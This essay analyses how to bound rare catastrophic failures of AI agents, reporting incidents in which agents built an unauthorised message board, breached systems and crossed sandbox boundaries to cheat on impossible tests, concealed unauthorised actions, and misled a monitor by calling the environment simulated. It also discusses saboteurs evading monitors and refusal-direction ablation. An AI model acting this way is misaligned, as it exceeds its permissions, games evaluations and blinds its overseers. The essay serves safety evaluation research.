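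The agents created a message board without OpenAI's authorisation. They sent about 70,000 messages and files on it, according to Cybersecurity Dive's account of a review by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI investigated after the agents caused an outage in early July. It cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem. Two days later the agents built a new board by different means and began to coordinate more aggressively, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment" among its lessons for alignment.

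It is unclear how much of this was contagion. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson notes that some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue the attack. But he adds that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. They also shared a motive. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), some of the test's tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models concluded that they were, which appears to have prompted the cheating. Similar agents given similar impossible tasks can misbehave in the same way without communicating. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs, and Anthropic found no sign of coordination between them.

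Failures that arrive together are far more dangerous than the same number spread out. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they fail independently, ten or more misbehave on the same day about once in nine million days. If they fail only when a certain file appears in their shared workspace, which happens on one day in a thousand, all 1,000 misbehave that day. The average is one misbehaving agent a day in both cases, so testing one agent at a time could not distinguish between the two cases.

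This is a strong argument for modelling the variation, including how runs depend on one another. The Hugging Face break-in was sustained and goal-directed, as the premise about grave harms requires, but the goal was only to get answers to a test. Anderson concludes that a safety case that relied on models having no coherent goals across contexts would fail against such correlated failures. A limit on aggregate risk could still work, but it would have to apply to the whole group of agents.

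Reading other agents' messages about an attack doesn't lead every model to join in. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, with a task that no model could complete honestly and a message board holding other agents' notes on the attack. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated company. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in settings that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. A model's training therefore seems to affect how likely it is to behave this way, though the simulation is weak evidence about a large group of agents working for days.

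In its April risk update, Anthropic argued that misalignment was very unlikely to spread to hundreds of copies of Mythos Preview over several days without a person noticing, because the copies communicate mostly through text that monitors or employees can read. The events at OpenAI don't refute this, since OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring for the evaluations. But an agent's text can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran its offline monitor on the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

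Anthropic's expectation of catching a rare saboteur also depends on how separate runs are related. The risk update assumes that a model decides roughly independently, at each of n good opportunities, whether to attack. A model that wants to attack exactly once does best with a probability of 1/n each time. Even then, the chance that it attacks either never or at least twice is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

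which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows. Anthropic concludes that a model that attacked at all would probably do so several times, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. The calculation doesn't support this, because about 37 of those 63 percentage points come from models that never attack. Among models that attack at least once, about 58% attack exactly once. Persistence would make repeated attacks more common, which would give the monitors more to find but could also mean more damage before anyone responded.

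### Rare overall, common in the setting

Anthropic's break-ins were a tiny fraction of what its models did. After discovering a fourth incident that its original search had missed, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million. But when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That figure is probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but even a far lower rate would not make the behaviour rare in that setting.

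Newer models do better. In another simulation, Anthropic gave models software and data-engineering tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic is cautious about applying its simulated results to real use, because models seem more willing to do harm when they conclude, correctly in these tests, that they are in a simulation.

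| Model and setting | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, monitored use | Dishonesty about unauthorised actions, or attempts to hide them | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Mythos Preview, simulated production systems | Destructive actions | 0.3% |
| Opus 5, simulated sandbox tasks | Attempts to cross the sandbox boundary | 15% of runs |
| Mythos 5.1, recreated break-in | At least one severely harmful action | 33% of runs |
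| Mythos 5, simulated sandbox tasks | Attempts to cross the sandbox boundary | 59% of runs |
| Mythos 5, recreated break-in | At least one severely harmful action | 82% of runs |

Only the concealment in the first row was anywhere near as rare as the log-clearing agent's deletions. The concealment rate is an average over many situations, so concealment could be common in a few of them. Nobody knows the rate for the deletions of users' files.

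OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, according to CyberScoop. That is a large improvement, but the remaining rate depends on the starting rate. If a model misbehaved in half of its test runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs, which is 5,000 times the log-clearing agent's rate.

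A behaviour that appears in 82% of runs in a particular setting is easy to find by testing that setting, since five test runs would miss it only about once in 5,000 attempts. Before the incidents, however, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The overall rate of one in 70 million mostly reflects how seldom the models were in that situation. The rate could rise sharply if companies gave agents more impossible tasks in badly isolated environments, even if the agents' policy stayed the same.

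## Can the whole output distribution be bounded?

Seven runs in 481 million may sound rare enough, but at that rate a company should expect about 15 severe break-ins in a billion runs. For a 95% chance of no catastrophe in a billion independent runs, the per-run probability p has to satisfy

(1 − p)^1,000,000,000 ≥ 0.95

so p can be at most about 5 × 10^-11, or one in 20 billion.

To show this by plain sampling, the company would run the agent n times and count the failures. If p were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than (1 − 5.1 × 10^-11)^n, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 6 × 10^10. The test would need about 58 times as many runs as the deployment, whatever the deployment's size. A single failure would raise that ratio to about 92. At one cent per run, 60 billion runs would cost $600 million, and runs of a capable agent often cost far more than a cent.

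Nobody is going to run such a test, so establishing a tail bound this strict requires another method. One is to make unlikely outputs impossible, and another is to estimate their probability without waiting for them to occur.

### Forbidding unlikely outputs

Top-p sampling, a common form of truncation, adds up the probabilities of the possible next tokens, starting with the most likely, and keeps only the tokens needed to reach a chosen share. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, and the share is 90%. The software keeps the first three, which add up to 95%, and removes the other two, so they can no longer occur. It then divides each remaining probability by 0.95 so that they add up to 100% again.

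Truncation works well for removing garbled text, but a harmful command whose tokens are all fairly likely can still be generated, and even becomes more likely. Suppose a command to delete the database has ten tokens, and at every step the command's next token is the one with a 25% chance. Without truncation, the command's probability is 0.25^10, or about one in a million. With truncation, each token has a 26.3% chance, and the command's probability rises to 1.6 in a million. Truncation can also remove the safe choice. If the 4% token would have begun a request for the user's permission, the agent can no longer ask at that point.

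Setting a minimum probability for whole outputs would not work either, because almost every long text is extremely improbable. An ordinary 500-token answer in which each token had an 80% chance of being chosen has a probability of about 10^-48. A threshold high enough to exclude a one-in-a-billion deletion command would also exclude nearly everything else the agent writes.

### Sampling from a model altered to misbehave

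Importance sampling makes harmful outputs more common and then corrects the estimate. Angell and colleagues apply it to a single request as follows:

1. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing.
2. They partly remove that direction while the model runs, which makes it more willing to give harmful answers.
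3. They draw k answers from this altered model, and an automated judge marks each answer x as harmful, h(x) = 1, or harmless, h(x) = 0.
4. They weight each harmful answer by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one.
5. They add up the weights and divide by k.

The estimate is therefore

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) p(x_i)/q(x_i)

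This gives the right result on average, because the altered model produces x with probability q(x), and q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x). The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Truncation could break this condition, since the two models may discard different tokens.

Suppose only two harmful answers are possible. The original model gives answer A with probability 8 × 10^-6 and answer B with probability 2 × 10^-6, so the true risk is 10^-5. The altered model gives A 20% of the time and B 10% of the time. Each A then has a weight of 4 × 10^-5, and each B a weight of 2 × 10^-5. In 1,000 draws, the tester should see about 200 As and 100 Bs:

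(200 × 4 × 10^-5 + 100 × 2 × 10^-5) / 1,000 = 10^-5

A thousand answers from the original model would have contained no harmful answer 99% of the time.

The hard part is deciding how far to alter the model. A stronger alteration produces harmful answers more often, but they are less like the ones the original would give, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes noisier. Angell and colleagues therefore either blend the altered model with the original or let it write only the opening tokens. In the second case, the original writes the rest of the answer with its usual probabilities, so the weight depends only on the opening.

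With these refinements, the method matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, two faults that appear in answers to innocent questions. One such question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. The method's advantage over plain sampling was largest when the fault was rare.

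However, 10,000 samples can't check an estimate far below 10^-4. Even at 10^-3, where the plain samples should contain about ten harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful answer in the plain samples, so the comparison covers only risks large enough to appear in those samples. Yet they report a risk of 5 × 10^-12 for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Checking that figure would require hundreds of billions of answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request is exactly zero, presumably because none of the sampled answers was harmful. The true risk can't be zero for a model that samples with plain softmax, because softmax gives every possible answer some probability.

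The method also requires access to the model's weights. For conversations, Angell and colleagues only sketch a version, which multiplies the ratios from all the turns. That product could vary enormously in a long agent run. If the ratio were either 0.5 or 2 on each of 20 turns, the product would range from about one millionth to about one million.

### What the altered model leaves out

Now suppose the alteration makes B more common but not A, so that the altered model gives A only once in a million answers. A's weight is now 8. If each test draws 1,000 answers, A doesn't appear in 999 out of 1,000 tests, and the tester gets an estimate of about 2 × 10^-6, a fifth of the true risk. In the remaining test, A appears once and raises the estimate to about 0.8%, 800 times the true risk. The average over all the tests is still correct, but a developer who runs one test will almost certainly get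 an estimate that is too low.

*PosteriorBench*, published in November 2026, shows that this is a practical problem. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million short responses from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to each of 20 real user prompts. They labelled all one billion responses for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using an em dash. From these they made 21 tasks in which the rate of the behaviour is known. The goal of each task is to build a sampler that uses little compute and produces the behaviour often (efficiency) and in the same forms and proportions as the original model (faithfulness).

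Every method had a drawback. Writing a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour was easy, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples of the behaviour kept improving and caught up after about a million calls, but finding those examples requires the sampling that the method is supposed to avoid. Steering the model's activations, as Angell and colleagues do, never produced enough examples on 9 of the 21 tasks. It always worked for swearing and never for goblins, whatever the behaviour's rate. Refusal may be an unusually easy case, because researchers already know how to find an activation direction for it.

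The benchmark also tested how well each sampler estimates a behaviour's rate. The number of draws needed for an accurate estimate is roughly

e^D / s

where s is the share of the sampler's responses that show the behaviour. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much less likely the sampler makes the original model's own examples. With fewer draws, the estimate is likely to be too low. In one swearing task, D was about 3 for a fine-tuned sampler, which would need at most a few hundred draws. For the best system prompt it was about 25, which implies tens of billions. The original model swore once in about 18,000 responses on that task, so plain sampling would have been far cheaper.

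Xun and colleagues made estimates from 960 draws. Samplers that needed fewer draws typically gave rates 7% too low. Those that needed more mostly underestimated the rate, and their error grew with the number of draws they needed. The better prompting methods were wrong by a factor of 20 to 90 on average, and fine-tuning at its largest budget was wrong by a factor of about four. But that budget included about three million plain samples. For a behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000, these alone would contain about 30 examples and give an estimate with a standard error of about 18%. The fine-tuned sampler would be worth using only for much rarer behaviours, which would provide hardly any examples to train on.

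Importance sampling is therefore better at showing that an agent is dangerous than that it is safe. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true risk, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true risk at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 10^-4 is good evidence that the true risk is at least 5 × 10^-6. A low estimate gives no matching guarantee that the true risk is low. Unless the tester has reason to believe that the altered model covers every form of the behaviour, ruling out a missed form takes about as many runs as plain sampling.

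### Estimating over inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied failures that come from rare inputs and called the problem *low probability estimation*. They set the temperature to zero, so all the randomness came from the input, and asked how often a random input would make the model produce a particular token. Sampled runs fit the same framework if we treat the random numbers used for sampling as part of the input.

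The models had only one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings such as English words or fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton could therefore run 4.3 billion inputs through each model and measure the true probabilities of output tokens. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

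Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the token more likely. A third split each of 65,536 internal states, taken just before the model's output, into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, and estimated the token's probability as the share of the resulting 4.3 billion synthetic states that led to the token. The simplest method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. It was barely more accurate than giving the same guess for every token. Bell curves have also done poorly at forecasting the riskiest queries.

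Importance sampling was the most accurate, but it works only if the search finds an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one chosen string is computationally infeasible, so a search would wrongly put the string's probability at zero, although anyone who knows how the function works can estimate it at about 2^-256.

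How much should such an error count? Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with

loss = r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model would not have. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

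The choice of penalty changed which method did best. Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of the simulated internal states pass each of nine successive thresholds, the estimate is 10^-9. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, this method did best on two of the three models and tied on the other. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to bound the tail should probably prefer the recombination method for that reason, although it may not overestimate on large models as it does on tiny ones.

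Even the "true" probabilities were uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10^-9 should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of nearly 50%. For much rarer tokens, researchers would have no reliable measurement to test their methods against.

### Estimating without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without needing an example of a catastrophic input. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million probability, the probability of catastrophe is 10^-18. An analyst who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples in total, whereas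 plain sampling would take about 10^18.

The estimate is so low almost entirely because it assumes the three conditions are independent. Suppose that once in a billion runs the model decides to cause harm and brings about all three conditions itself. The true probability would then be at least 10^-9, a billion times the estimate, but the measured rate of each condition would rise by only one part in a thousand, so the analyst would have to find the shared cause inside the model.

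In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes the Center's goal as breaking a model down into pieces that "can't conspire against you". The rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a model outputs 1 on all of 100 test inputs, an estimate based on sampling would be that it nearly always outputs 1. An estimator that follows the rule counts only those 100 inputs as producing 1 until there is a structural reason to expect the same on others.

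So far, this approach has worked mainly on simple systems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers basic neural networks with random, untrained weights. The method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network. For wide networks, it estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes this as an early step.

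Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and the Center doesn't yet know how to describe that structure or use it in an estimate. The researcher writes that the team doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Accurately estimating how often an arbitrary efficient program gives a certain output is also at least NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. The Center hopes that watching training will reveal enough about a model to detect deliberate misbehaviour. That seems a reasonable direction for research, but a developer can't use it to certify an agent today.

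### When the judge is wrong more often than the agent

All these estimates also require a way to decide which outputs are harmful. Suppose an automated judge wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless runs, and the agent misbehaves once in a million runs. A million runs then produce about 1,001 flags, of which one is for actual misbehaviour.

Subtracting the expected false alarms hardly helps. To measure the judge's error rate with a standard error of one in a million, the tester would need about a billion runs known to be harmless, and the uncertainty would still be as large as the risk being measured. Having a second judge review the flagged runs works better. If it also wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, about one false alarm will remain alongside the real case. For behaviours that a text search could not detect, Xun and colleagues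 counted a response only if two different models agreed, though two models may well misread the same answer in the same way.

False alarms can distort importance sampling estimates even more. Suppose the original model refuses a request almost every time and the altered model refuses 10% of the time. Refusals then have an average weight of about 10. If the judge mistakes one refusal for a harmful answer in a sample of 1,000 draws, the error adds about 10/1,000, or 1 percentage point, to the estimate. If the true risk is 10^-5, the estimate is then about 1,000 times too high.

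Missed failures matter less if they are random. A judge that misses half of harmful outputs makes the estimate too low by a factor of two, which is minor when other errors reach a factor of 90. A type of harm that the judge never recognises is more dangerous. The Alignment Research Center worries that a capable model could work out which harmful actions a weaker judge will always miss, and take only those. Even an accurate estimate of how often the judge detects harm would then exclude the harm the model causes.

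Wu and Hilton suggest a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could not meet it by accident. This should reduce false alarms, though it would also exclude lesser harms. Some failures hardly need a judge. For example, the engineer with the log-clearing agent can run it on a copy of the server and check whether the database is still there. Misleading the user or planting a subtle security hole is much harder to detect automatically.

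### When the inputs change

Even a perfect risk estimate holds only for the mix of inputs it was measured on. Suppose an agent deletes the database whenever it receives one unusual kind of job and never otherwise, and one in a billion test jobs is of that kind. The measured risk is 10^-9 per job. If a software update then makes one in 1,000 jobs that kind, the risk rises to 10^-3, although the agent's policy hasn't changed.

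A bound can still hold in weaker form if the mix of inputs changes by a limited amount. If no input becomes more than K times as common as it was in the test, the total risk can rise by at most a factor of K. A company that had proved a limit of 5 × 10^-11 per run could therefore still claim 5 × 10^-9 if inputs became up to 100 times as common. At that rate, though, a billion runs would almost certainly include a catastrophe. If deployment brings an input that the test could never have produced, K is infinite and the bound no longer limits the risk.

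Broadening the test distribution, as Hilton proposed, has limits. In the extreme case, testers could draw every token at random, giving every possible input some chance of appearing. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 20-token request would have a probability of about 10^-94. An estimator would have to distinguish that probability from zero to detect an agent that failed only on that request.

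A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that testers can't produce. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet but somebody probably will. It proposes understanding the likely inputs at least as well as the model does. *A Mike's-Eye View* would allow ordinary sampling to learn what users ask, because training may have shaped the model to fool its testers but hasn't shaped the world in that way. This seems fair for homework requests, but much less so for messages from attackers or other AI agents, who may be trying to trigger a failure.

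### What a partial bound can support

No current method can show that a capable agent's risk stays below 5 × 10^-11 across everything it might do. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can still rely on a weaker bound. Parulekar and Liu offer their estimates as "diagnostic evidence" rather than guarantees, to be combined with tests on real inputs and an analysis of the specific deployment.

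Claims that a system is unsafe are the easiest to support. If importance sampling gives an estimate of 10^-4 for a harmful behaviour and a person confirms that the harmful outputs are real, a developer has good reason to cancel a deployment of a billion runs. An estimate of 10^-12 is much weaker grounds for going ahead, because the sampler may have missed a form of the behaviour.

Plain sampling can support a positive claim on a smaller scale. If the log-clearing agent completes three million realistic test jobs on copies of the server without deleting the database, the engineer can be 95% confident that the risk per job is below one in a million. At that level, the total risk over about 51,000 similar jobs would be at most 5%. She would need a new test if she changed the model, its instructions or the type of server.

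For a billion jobs, she would need to reduce the risk by a further factor of about 20,000. A permission check that stopped all but one in 20,000 deletion attempts would be enough, if the agent's attempts were no more likely than others to get past it. That assumption may be reasonable when a mishandled variable causes the deletion attempt, but it is much less reasonable when the agent looks for a way around the check in order to finish its task.
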